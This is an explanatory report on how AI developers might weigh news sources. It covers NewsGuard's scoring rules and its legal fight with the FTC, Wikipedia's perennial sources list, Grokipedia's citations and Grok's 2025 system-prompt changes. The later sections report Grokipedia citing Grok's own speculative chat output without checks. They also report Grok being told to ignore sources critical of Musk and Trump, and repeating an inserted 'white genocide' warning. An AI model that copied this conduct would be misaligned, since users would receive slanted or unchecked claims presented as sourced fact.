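| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 | Using first names only |

A site gets all the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard admits that this can make the scores less precise, but considers partial points unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites. A criterion that doesn't apply counts as a pass, so a site without advertisements gets the 7.5 points for labelling them. NewsGuard calls sites that score 60 to 74 "credible with exceptions" and those below 60 unreliable. It gives its strongest warning to sites that score below 40. Satire sites and platforms for users' posts get a description but no score.

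The first criterion requires the most judgment. A claim counts as false if the evidence against it is so clear that a reasonable, careful person would be unlikely to make it. A site can publish some significant false claims and still pass if NewsGuard thinks they don't put visitors at significant risk of being misled. The criterion also covers factual statements in opinion pieces.

The rule on corrections is more mechanical. NewsGuard looks for at least one correction a year, so a small site that is at least a year old could lose 12.5 points even if it made no errors.

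If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, NewsGuard asks the publisher for comment before it publishes the rating. It includes relevant replies in the "Nutrition Label", the written report behind each score, and senior staff check the facts. Publishers can report errors later or, as NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings* explains, change their practices and ask for a new review. The company says that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with it. A site can gain all 25 points for the last four criteria in the table by disclosing more about itself, without reporting any more accurately.

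### Working back from a score of 22.5

One America News, a conservative broadcaster, had a NewsGuard score of 22.5 in early 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*. Because NewsGuard gives no partial marks, readers can use that score to work out some of the broadcaster's results on individual criteria.

It can't have passed the first criterion, because 22 points would leave 0.5 to find and no criterion is worth less than 5. It can't have passed the second either, because 18 points would leave 4.5. The score must come from the other seven criteria, and there are only three ways to make it:

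12.5 + 10 = 22.5

12.5 + 5 + 5 = 22.5

10 + 7.5 + 5 = 22.5

One America News therefore failed six or seven of the nine criteria, including the two with the most points.

The number of criteria a site fails is a much poorer guide. News Literacy Matters (2019) reported that the Russian state outlet RT had failed five, which could have given it anything from 25 to 65 points, depending on which five. Fox News had failed three but still had a green label. According to NewsGuard's *Note to Users*, NewsGuard gave green labels to sites with at least 60 points and red labels to the rest until it began displaying numerical scores. By 2022 Fox News had a score of 57, so a developer who kept only sites with 60 or more would have included it in 2019 but not in 2022.

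A site can also fail the two heaviest criteria, pass the rest and score exactly 60, which NewsGuard calls credible with exceptions. This is probably rare, because a site that repeatedly leaves serious falsehoods uncorrected also fails the corrections criterion, which lowers its score to 47.5.

### Who buys the ratings

Consumers can subscribe to a browser extension that shows scores next to links in search results and social media feeds. Advertisers buy the ratings because software places most online advertisements, and an average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, too many to check by hand. NewsGuard reported, for example, that the American insurer GEICO was unintentionally the largest advertiser on the Russian state outlet Sputnik in 2019.

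Since 2023, NewsGuard has also sold its data to AI developers. They can use the ratings to select training documents or rank search results, and can check a model's answers against a separate database of known false claims. Microsoft, the best-known customer, has used NewsGuard's data in Bing's chatbot. Developers rarely disclose what data they license, so NewsGuard may also have undisclosed customers.

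In May 2026, NewsGuard announced that its ratings appear with answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. A browser extension probably adds them to the page, as NewsGuard's already does with search results. An extension can do this without the chatbot developer's involvement, so the announcement doesn't mean that OpenAI or Google has adopted the ratings. Scores added this way may help the reader, but they can't affect which sources the model chooses because they appear after it has chosen them.

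A developer who did want the scores to affect the choice couldn't use them directly as source priors. A perfectly accurate site would score 80 if it didn't label its advertising, disclose its owner or name an editor, so a score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of a site's claims are true. To use Bayes' rule, the developer would need to know how often sites with a given score are right, which NewsGuard's scores don't measure.

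### The critics' case

Newsmax, a conservative cable network with a low NewsGuard score, has accused NewsGuard of bias against conservative media since 2022. Some officials who agree with Newsmax now have power over companies that use the ratings. In a November 2024 letter to technology companies, Brendan Carr, who has since become chair of the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, who became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2025, had written that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Sues FTC, Claims Omnicom/IPG Condition Unconstitutional*.

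The critics' most striking example is that NewsGuard rated China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, above Newsmax, an American broadcaster. They argue that a rating system that ranks them this way must be measuring the wrong thing.

They have a point about the criteria. A state newspaper gets 25 points if it names its owner, editor and writers and labels its advertisements, and 10 more if its headlines are accurate, even if it isn't free to contradict the government. Under NewsGuard's rules, a government-owned outlet can fail the first criterion for uncritically quoting its owner's false claims, even if it quotes them accurately. But this rule applies only "in some cases", most likely when the outlet has no charter protecting its independence. Under the second criterion, one-sided political coverage can count against a site that hides who funds it, so a state outlet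 that discloses its owner avoids at least that reason for failing.

The comparison with Newsmax is less damaging if the score measures only how far a site follows nine journalistic practices, as NewsGuard claims. It would be a problem for an AI developer who treated the scores as a general ranking of believability.

The critics also object to how advertisers used the scores. If a few large agencies use the same list to decide where thousands of clients advertise, a low score can cost an outlet revenue across the whole market. Ferguson claimed in 2024 that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts", possibly illegally, to censor conservative and independent media. A low rating in a browser extension only warns readers, but he thought the same rating in an agency's software could put an outlet out of business.

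### NewsGuard's replies and the evidence on bias

NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that many left-leaning outlets score below comparable right-leaning ones. Its complaint points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the Washington Examiner higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than Daily Kos. It also suggests that Newsmax's campaign is commercially motivated, because Newsmax competes for advertisers with conservative outlets that have better scores. The three pairs show that NewsGuard doesn't always rate left-leaning outlets above right-leaning ones, but NewsGuard chose the pairs, so they don't rule out a smaller bias across thousands of sites.

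Better evidence comes from a study by Lühring, Metzler and colleagues of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries. The study found no evidence of bias against conservative outlets, according to the Complexity Science Hub (2025), a research institute in Vienna where several of the researchers work. They also checked by hand which American, British and German sites were missing from NewsGuard's database. It included almost all sites with substantial traffic, and the missing ones didn't lean consistently left or right.

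Right-leaning American sites did get lower scores. The researchers attribute this to the many small, highly partisan sites on the right that lack editorial practices such as corrections and disclosure. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on NewsGuard's own criteria. It doesn't address the objection that those criteria favour established newsrooms, or the suspicion that analysts excuse in the New York Times what they would punish in Newsmax.

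The second suspicion would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give NewsGuard's analysts the same articles and corrections page under different outlets' names, as others have done with language models, and see whether the verdicts changed. They could also check whether lower-rated outlets publish more errors by having fact-checkers count the mistakes in random articles from outlets across the range of scores, with the outlets' names hidden. Apparently nobody has published either test. NewsGuard's ratings agree fairly well with those of other professional raters, but most of those raters don't count errors in random samples either.

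There is decent evidence that NewsGuard doesn't select sites to make conservatives look bad, but much less evidence about how well its scores predict accuracy, which an AI developer would care about more.

### From a demand for documents to an appeal

On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Its 31 requests covered subjects including NewsGuard's methods, ratings, customers and finances, going back to the start of 2018. NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages and met FTC staff at least ten times. In January 2026 the staff accepted that NewsGuard had satisfied all but five of the requests, and narrowed four of those. The next day, NewsGuard petitioned the FTC to cancel the whole demand.

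Meanwhile, the FTC had used a merger to change how agencies could use ratings. In June 2025 it approved Omnicom's purchase of Interpublic (IPG), on the condition that the merged company stay out of agreements that steer advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, ranks Omnicom as the third-largest buyer of advertising space and Interpublic as the fourth-largest. Newsmax, the British channel GB News and a conservative group were among the commenters who worried that the condition's wording might be too weak. In September the FTC expanded the definition of such viewpoints to cover "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

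The final wording doesn't name NewsGuard, but it closely describes the company's product. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, objected that the order "inserts the government into decisions" about which outlets should get advertising money, as MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* (2025) reported.

NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026, represented by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group. It argued that the FTC was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions, and that the demand for documents was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. It asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the FTC from enforcing the demand and the merger condition while the case continued.

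At a hearing early in the year, Judge Dabney Friedrich pressed NewsGuard to say how the FTC had harmed it. Its lawyer said that several advertising companies had backed out of contracts and that NewsGuard had stopped some of its reporting on domestic misinformation. He put the cost of complying with the demand at over 30% of NewsGuard's total revenue, according to Courthouse News. In its written petition to the FTC, NewsGuard had put the cost at more than 28% of its revenue from services to advertisers, which is a smaller burden if most of its income comes from elsewhere.

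The FTC rejected NewsGuard's petition in March. On 15 April the FTC (2026) and a coalition of states announced action over what they called collusion among the largest advertising agencies. Three more advertising groups, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP, agreed to settlements like Omnicom's. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that they may not direct advertising according to publishers' viewpoints or a third party's journalistic standards unless a client tells them to. An advertiser can therefore still ask its agency to use NewsGuard, but the agency can't apply the ratings to every client by default.

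The FTC then withdrew its demand for documents, telling the court that the settlements had resolved the issues behind it. NewsGuard argued that the settlements had made matters worse by extending the restriction to three more groups. Crovitz accused the FTC of pressing agencies into "a speech-based, group boycott of ratings like ours", according to The Washington Times (2026).

Friedrich denied the injunction after the FTC withdrew the demand. NewsGuard's lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (*FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*) that she did so because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. She left NewsGuard free to ask again, but it appealed at once.

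The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 6 October 2026. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's lawyer again argued for an injunction. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned him about what harm the FTC had caused. The judges had apparently not ruled by early December. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so a decision against NewsGuard wouldn't settle whether the FTC retaliated against it.

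### The FTC's own argument

The FTC sets out its case most fully in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson's March decision rejecting the petition. NewsGuard had cited his public statements as evidence of bias, so he was partly ruling on a complaint about himself.

The order describes an antitrust investigation. Competing companies may each decide not to advertise on a site, but agreeing with each other not to can be an illegal boycott. The FTC wanted to know whether agencies and advertisers had used shared lists of unsuitable sites to coordinate such a boycott, and thought NewsGuard might have relevant documents. The order cites a congressional staff report in which an advertising body recommended that its members work with organisations such as NewsGuard. This recommendation would be some evidence of coordination, but not evidence that NewsGuard organised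 it.

Ferguson argues that the demand wasn't retaliation. He says the FTC had sent 17 such demands, including some to agencies and trade associations that don't rate news, so NewsGuard would have received one whatever it had published. He describes his statements about advertising boycotts as ordinary announcements of enforcement priorities. He also says that the demand carried no fine, that NewsGuard would have had to comply only if a court ordered it to, and that NewsGuard had not identified in its petition any speech it had changed because of the demand.

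The number of recipients is a fair point but not conclusive, because an agency could pursue several critics at once. Some of the other recipients, such as the Global Disinformation Index and the liberal watchdog Media Matters, also publish criticism of news sources or platforms. In a separate case, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters as probable retaliation, and the FTC appealed. Ferguson says the cases differ because Media Matters could point to a particular article that it believed had provoked the FTC, whereas NewsGuard cited its ratings in general.

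He also argues that the Omnicom condition can't be evidence of retaliation because it came after the demand, but later events can still be evidence of why someone sent it. It matters more whether the FTC needed such broad wording to prevent collusion. A ban on agreements between competing agencies would address a boycott directly. The condition also covers an agency's agreement with a single ratings company, even if no other agency is involved. The FTC answers that the merger made coordination easier, so it was reasonable to remove Omnicom's ability to take part.

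NewsGuard also says it has less than 0.1% of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites. A company with such a small share is unlikely to have led a boycott, though it could still have useful records of one.

The orders bind advertising groups, not AI companies, so AI developers can still license NewsGuard's ratings, though the dispute could discourage them from doing so. The FTC asked NewsGuard to identify its customers, Carr's letter went to technology companies, and Senator Ted Cruz publicised a letter putting pressure on Microsoft. A developer that wanted to avoid political trouble might prefer to rely on the trust in sources that its model learned in training, which is harder to see or object to.

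### Ratings as opinions

NewsGuard has also had to defend itself against Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating. The site sued NewsGuard for defamation in 2023. It also claimed that NewsGuard was acting for the US government and had therefore violated the site's First Amendment rights.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the case in March 2025. According to extracts published by NewsGuard, she found too little to suggest that the government controlled NewsGuard's decisions, and held that the disputed statements were "non-actionable expressions of opinion" and that Consortium News hadn't plausibly shown them to be false.

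The ruling helps NewsGuard against the FTC because the First Amendment protects even biased opinions about news sources. It is a weaker reason for AI developers to use the ratings. NewsGuard can apply public criteria carefully and still be giving an opinion, since someone has to decide what counts as "significant" or "egregiously misleading". A developer that builds the scores into a model adopts those decisions, and a user who sees only the model's answer couldn't tell.

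### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of 168 chatbot answers about elections. It found that 81 answers (48.2%) cited partisan sites designed to look like local news outlets. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

Schuster and colleagues found that models tend to favor information from newspapers, even invented ones, over information from private individuals, and a partisan group can easily give its website a newspaper's name. If the site publishes mostly true stories selected to help one party, a chatbot could miss the bias completely even if it is good at debunking false claims, as most were in NPR's test.

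The 48.2% figure is for citations, not errors, and a partisan site can give the right date for a primary. But the reader may then trust the same site's account of a candidate. The lack of disclosure is therefore more worrying than the citations themselves, since a chatbot could cite the site and also say who pays for it.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this finding, because it sells developers the data that would let a chatbot recognise these sites. It also decided which sites counted as partisan. The count may still be right, and another group could check it by looking up who owns each site.

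Buying the scores might not solve the problem either. A site could publish nothing false but hide the political group that funds it and run one-sided stories without admitting its point of view. Under NewsGuard's rules, it could fail on responsible presentation (18 points), news and opinion (12.5) and ownership (7.5), pass everything else, and score 62. A filter set at 60 would let it through. To catch it, a developer would have to use the result for each criterion instead of the total.

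## Wikipedia's list of reliable and unreliable sources

NewsGuard sells its ratings, but Wikipedia's volunteer editors publish theirs for free. Under the English Wikipedia's guideline, editors should use independent, published sources known for checking facts. Editors kept arguing about whether the same outlets met this standard, so in 2018 they began recording the conclusions in a list of "perennial sources".

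The list is on a page called *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, which is labeled an information page rather than a policy. It covers only sources that editors have discussed repeatedly, so readers can't infer anything about an outlet's reliability from its absence. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, counted 880 domains on the list, far fewer than NewsGuard has rated.

| Category | What editors may do | Examples |
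|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Normally cite it | New York Times, Wall Street Journal, CNN, Al Jazeera |
| Marginally reliable | Decide case by case | National Review, Salon, China Daily |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it, and never use it for facts about living people | Daily Wire, The Federalist, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | Cite it only in a few cases, such as for what it says about itself | Daily Mail, Newsmax, Occupy Democrats, RT |
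| Blacklisted | Not link to it, because the software blocks the link | Natural News, OpIndia, The Points Guy |

The last category, blacklisting, is a separate mechanism used mainly against spam, according to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources. Editors blacklisted The Points Guy, a travel site, over its relationships with the credit card companies it covers. They both deprecated and blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and a Wikipedia page gives doxxing (exposing people's private identities) as a reason, according to Particle.news' *Cruz Demands Answers From Wikimedia on Alleged Bias and Coordinated Antisemitic Edits*. A developer who scored the five categories from 5 to 1 would therefore be mixing accuracy with other concerns, such as spam and doxxing.

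### Two decisions

To change a rating, an editor usually opens a "request for comment" on a public noticeboard. Other editors argue for some weeks. Then someone who stayed out of the argument writes up the consensus, and is supposed to weigh the arguments, not just count the votes.

The Daily Mail became the first source deprecated in this way in February 2017. Supporters of a ban cited poor fact-checking, sensationalism and "flat-out fabrication". An editor in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 404* (2023) recalled the accusation that the paper had repeatedly invented quotes. Opponents replied that the Mail was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. An editorial in The Times suggested that Wikipedia's editors mostly disliked the paper's opinions. Wikipedia's editors reaffirmed the decision in 2018.

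A later dispute, over the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), had a more complicated outcome. The ADL is an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and publishes widely used data on it. In April 2024 editors began to discuss its reliability on three subjects: the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, antisemitism, and the hate symbols in its database. About 120 editors took part over two months. Some defended the ADL on everything, and others called it categorically unreliable. Critics objected that the ADL had changed its methods so that some pro-Palestinian protests counted as antisemitic incidents, and that its definition of antisemitism was too broad.

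In June, Wikipedia's editors rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including its claims that pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic. They considered it roughly reliable on antisemitism that doesn't involve Israel or Zionism. They trusted its hate symbol database to show that a symbol exists, but not to explain the symbol's history. An administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL was a pro-Israel advocacy group that had published misinformation without retracting it.

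The ADL said the downgrade was part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's servers, replied that it doesn't intervene in how editors classify sources.

### A debate instead of a scorecard

Wikipedia's editors can rate a source differently for different subjects and periods, whereas NewsGuard would have given the ADL one score, if it rated it at all. The editors rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020, when Red Ventures bought it. They reached no consensus on the next two years, and they rate it generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. Such ratings are closer to what a good source prior requires, but a model can use them only if the article's date is available, and developers often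 remove dates from the corpus.

The drawback of this flexibility is that nobody can recalculate a rating, because Wikipedia's editors have no formula like NewsGuard's. The perennial sources list refers readers in doubt to the discussions behind each entry, which are public but can run to hundreds of thousands of words, as those on Fox News did. The participants are self-selected, and many use pseudonyms.

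Wikipedia's editors, like NewsGuard, rate China Daily above Newsmax, a ranking that NewsGuard's critics find absurd. But they reverse NewsGuard's ranking in two of the three pairs it offered as evidence of its fairness. They rate MSNBC as generally reliable and Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science, and they deprecated the Daily Caller but not Daily Kos. This could mean that Wikipedia's editors lean left, or that NewsGuard's points for disclosure and labelling make some outlets look more reliable than they are.

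Editors also have a rule of thumb for claims that pass from one outlet to another. On the noticeboard, one advised that if the BBC reports something, the BBC's endorsement counts even if the Daily Mail printed it too. This works if the BBC checked the claim, but it would fail for the commercial Chinese newspapers that print scripted articles.

### Two routes into a model

The first route is through Wikipedia's articles. There is good evidence that ratings affect what the articles cite. Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that after editors deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median lifespan of citations to it fell by more than two-thirds. The ratings' effect on the articles' wording is harder to measure. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argues that classifying sources led editors to take sides on contested subjects, and that this made the articles firmly opposed to pseudoscience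 and conspiracy theories.

Developers then train models on the articles, sometimes several times, as OLMo 2's developers did. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and now criticises it, told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that chatbots had given him details about theology that he could find online only in Wikipedia, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. This is only an anecdote, but it is unsurprising. AI search engines also read Wikipedia while answering. It supplied about 12% of the citations in Google's AI Mode in 2025, according to PPC Land's *xAI launches Grokipedia with 885,279 articles as Wikipedia alternative* (2025).

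A model very probably learns facts that Wikipedia's editors took from approved sources, but it doesn't necessarily learn to trust those sources. If a developer keeps an article's prose and drops its footnotes, the remaining text may not show which newspaper a fact came from. Nobody seems to have compared models trained with and without the footnotes.

The second route is the list itself. It is public, other websites have copies, and newspapers have reported its most controversial ratings, so large models have almost certainly been trained on some of those ratings. It isn't known whether the models follow them. In the masthead experiment, the model trusted the Daily Mail far more than the Sun, though editors had deprecated both. This counts against simple copying, but the result comes from one small model. A developer could also use the list directly as a filter, but it isn't publicly known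 whether any has.

### Sanger, Congress and the Foundation

In *Abolish source blacklists*, one of nine proposals he published in 2025, Sanger calls the list ideologically one-sided. He argues that editors treat it as strict but unofficial policy, and that banning a whole outlet also excludes its valid information. He wants editors to be free to cite blacklisted outlets again. In another proposal, *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he asks that articles not take sides on divisive topics, even where one side dominates academia or the mainstream media. According to Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, he would also allow competing articles on the same subject, each with a declared point of view.

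In *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 365* (2021), an angry editor accused another of removing a citation only because the source had a poor rating, and insisted that even deprecated doesn't mean "to be removed on sight". The list's rules, at least as written, support that view. Editors deprecated Occupy Democrats, a left-wing site, in 2018, but the list still allows citations to it for opinions, though not for facts.

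Even some of Wikipedia's harshest critics want to keep its bans on sources. The Wikipedia Flood (2025), a blog that considers Wikipedia's articles on Israel badly biased, warns that without the bans editors could cite blogs, YouTube videos and Al Mayadeen, which the blog calls an organ of Hezbollah.

Members of Congress have also pressed the Wikimedia Foundation. On 30 April 2025, 23 lawmakers from both parties wrote to it about antisemitism, anti-Israel bias and possible abuse by coordinated groups (Walker, 2025, *US Lawmakers Pen Letter to Wikimedia Foundation Expressing ‘Concern’ Over Anti-Israel Bias*). In October, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, sent a letter that compared the list's ratings of CNN and MSNBC with those of Fox News and the Heritage Foundation, and asked how Wikipedia decides which category a source belongs in (Washington Examiner, *Cruz presses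 Wikipedia to address concerns ‘systemic bias’ is promoting left-wing ideology*).

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia* presents Cruz's letter as a warning about how Wikipedia's bias affects AI systems. *Cruz presses Wikipedia on bias amid growing conservative criticism* quotes him as writing that "every major large language model has been trained on the platform". This is probably true, though most developers don't publish enough about their training data to confirm it.

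David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the same connection on social media. He called Wikipedia "hopelessly biased" and said it was a huge problem that it had become a trusted source for training AI models. White replied in *Tagged #Wikipedia* that nobody forces AI companies to train on it. She is right that the companies make that decision, but Sacks was complaining about its effect, which would be the same even if they were forced.

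Rogers, a lawyer for the Foundation, answered Cruz that volunteers write both the articles and the editorial policies, in public discussions, and that readers can follow the sources for themselves (his fuller reply is in *Ted Cruz doesn’t seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*). *Ted Cruz accuses Wikipedia of bias citing dubious sources* adds that Cruz had asked for policies that Wikipedia already publishes in great detail, and had relied on weak studies from conservative think tanks. These replies address who sets the ratings and whether the process is open, but an open process can still produce slanted ratings if most participants share the same politics.

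### Measuring the lean

Conservative outlets in the lower categories might be there because they are less accurate, so counting them wouldn't show that the list is politically biased. No study seems to have compared how the list rates left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that have equally good records for accuracy. Researchers have instead measured political bias in Wikipedia's articles.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarizes some earlier work that found Wikipedia's articles tend to describe public figures on the right somewhat more negatively than those on the left. The study itself compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a less biased rival to Wikipedia.

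Vlahos and colleagues compared the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four language models rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The researchers then tested how the ratings varied with nine positions of the politician's party, which human experts had coded. The models rated Wikipedia's articles as biased 29.7% of the time and Grokipedia's 39% of the time. Wikipedia's articles tended to favour socially liberal politicians, while Grokipedia's favoured politicians on the economic right and were less favourable to socially liberal ones.

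All four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, though the difference was only 0.04 points for Grok, compared with 0.24 for Claude. The judges disagreed widely about what counts as bias. DeepSeek called 86.9% of articles neutral, while Claude called 25% neutral.

One objection is that the researchers based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's. When they removed the definition for a sample of 100 politicians, 93.8% of the ratings kept the same direction. A harder objection to answer is that all four models probably learned from Wikipedia what an encyclopedia article should sound like. If so, Wikipedia would have an advantage that changing the prompt could not remove.

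*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares American politicians' biographies on Grokipedia and Wikipedia, without judging which encyclopedia is neutral. Koch and Posztos used a classifier to score each sentence by the probability that its author supports conservatives minus the probability that its author supports liberals. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version scored as more conservative for 89% of 572 Republicans and 53% of 590 Democrats.

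It would be natural to conclude that Grokipedia favours Republicans, but the researchers found a different pattern when they looked at 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress. These give each politician a score on a scale that runs roughly from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In November 2026 the difference between the two biographies followed

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × politician's score

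The shift is zero at a score of about −0.30. A politician with a score of 0.5 shifts 0.18 to the right, and one at −0.6 shifts 0.07 to the left. Among Democrats, the shifts roughly cancel out. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of their supporters. But their classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's views. Wikipedia's biographies also sound more conservative the more conservative their subjects are, but the slope is about half as steep as Grokipedia's.

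### What Grokipedia cites

Musk said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", according to PolitiFact. Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia within days of its launch and compared 883,858 articles with Wikipedia's. About 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. The other articles and their sources differed more from Wikipedia's.

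| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

The last two rows show the most dramatic differences but are the least fair comparisons. Grokipedia's articles are much longer and have about twice as many citations, so each has more chances to include a bad one. Blacklisting also partly targets spam. The first row has a different problem. Newspapers dominate the list, but Grokipedia cites fewer of them and more academic and government sources, most of which the list doesn't cover. Of the 100 sites it cites most, 19 are academic, compared with two for Wikipedia. Some of the fall from 12.7% to 7.7% may therefore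 reflect a change in source type rather than a loss of quality.

The rise in unreliable sources is harder to explain away. Using Wikipedia's list to judge Wikipedia's rival is rather circular, so Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with the pooled expert scores from Lin and colleagues. Sites scoring 0.2 or less made up three times as large a share of Grokipedia's citations as of Wikipedia's, though still only 0.03%. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, and Wikipedia cited neither. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial arm, but did this study independently.)

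Grokipedia also cited 1,050 conversations with Grok. In one, a user asked the chatbot to find damaging information about Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grok's reply ended with a note that some of the information was speculative, and a claim from that reply appears near the start of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article. The model used its own earlier output as a source, and there is no sign that anyone checked it first.

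Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, thinks that Wikipedia could still learn from Grokipedia, because AI is good at finding details in obscure corners of the internet. The figures on sources describe Grokipedia's first version. Vlahos and colleagues found that articles on the politicians they studied shrank from about 15,500 words to 6,500 in the next version. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, report that Grokipedia seems to have had another mass rewrite on 14 March 2026.

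### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

In January 2026 the Guardian asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and the model cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. Topics included the pay of Iran's Basij militia and the life of the historian Richard Evans. Particle.news' *Tests Show ChatGPT’s GPT-5.2 Citing xAI’s AI‑Written Grokipedia on Niche Topics* notes that ChatGPT didn't cite Grokipedia on the attack on the US Capitol or on HIV/AIDS. ChatGPT may cite Grokipedia mostly when few other pages are available, but the test was too small to establish that.

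*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, by the marketing software company Ahrefs, counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia by AI systems, against 24.9 million of Wikipedia. Grokipedia is therefore a minor source, but AI systems cited it often for its size. Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations but 1,615 times as much traffic, so relative to traffic, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. Readers and AI systems evidently use different criteria to choose between the two. Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Grokipedia.

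Errors in Grokipedia can also last a long time. DiResta and Robertson found no article that had changed after 24 April 2026, and by August more than 13,000 suggested edits were waiting for review. Grok began processing suggestions again in September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026).

A chatbot that finds the same fact in Wikipedia and Grokipedia may treat the match as confirmation, although Grok often just copied the fact from Wikipedia. For instance, both articles on an Indian power station contained the same grammatical error, "Commissioned on 1996". The Grokipedia article carried no notice that the text came from Wikipedia.

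## What developers tell their models about sources

A developer can write its own instructions about sources instead of buying or borrowing ratings. The best-documented example is Grok, because xAI, which also develops Grokipedia, publishes many of the chatbot's system prompts and changed them several times in 2025. Grok also answers questions publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network, so users soon noticed when an instruction went wrong.

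### Grok's instructions, February to July 2025

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk had nothing to do with it, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The employee had come from OpenAI and, according to Babuschkin, hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also argued that the episode showed the value of leaving the prompts open.

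This line excluded sources for what they claimed, which is quite different from setting a source prior. Grok would ignore both Reuters and an anonymous account if they reported that Musk had spread misinformation, and keep both if they denied it. Even if Grok then weighed the remaining sources perfectly, it could still reach the wrong answer.

In May, another employee, acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok repeated in public until xAI disabled it. In response, xAI published its prompts on GitHub, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). An update to the prompt that month included a warning not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

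Musk was still unhappy with Grok's sources in June. When Grok answered that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a user complained, and Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. The technology news site The Decoder reports in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* that several studies support Grok's answer. Musk had also criticised Grok for relying on Rolling Stone and Media Matters.

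On 6 or 7 July (accounts differ), xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". In the same update, it also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that it could substantiate (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). The table lists these instructions and two later changes.

| Date in 2025 | Instruction about sources | Other changes around the same time |
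|---|---|---|
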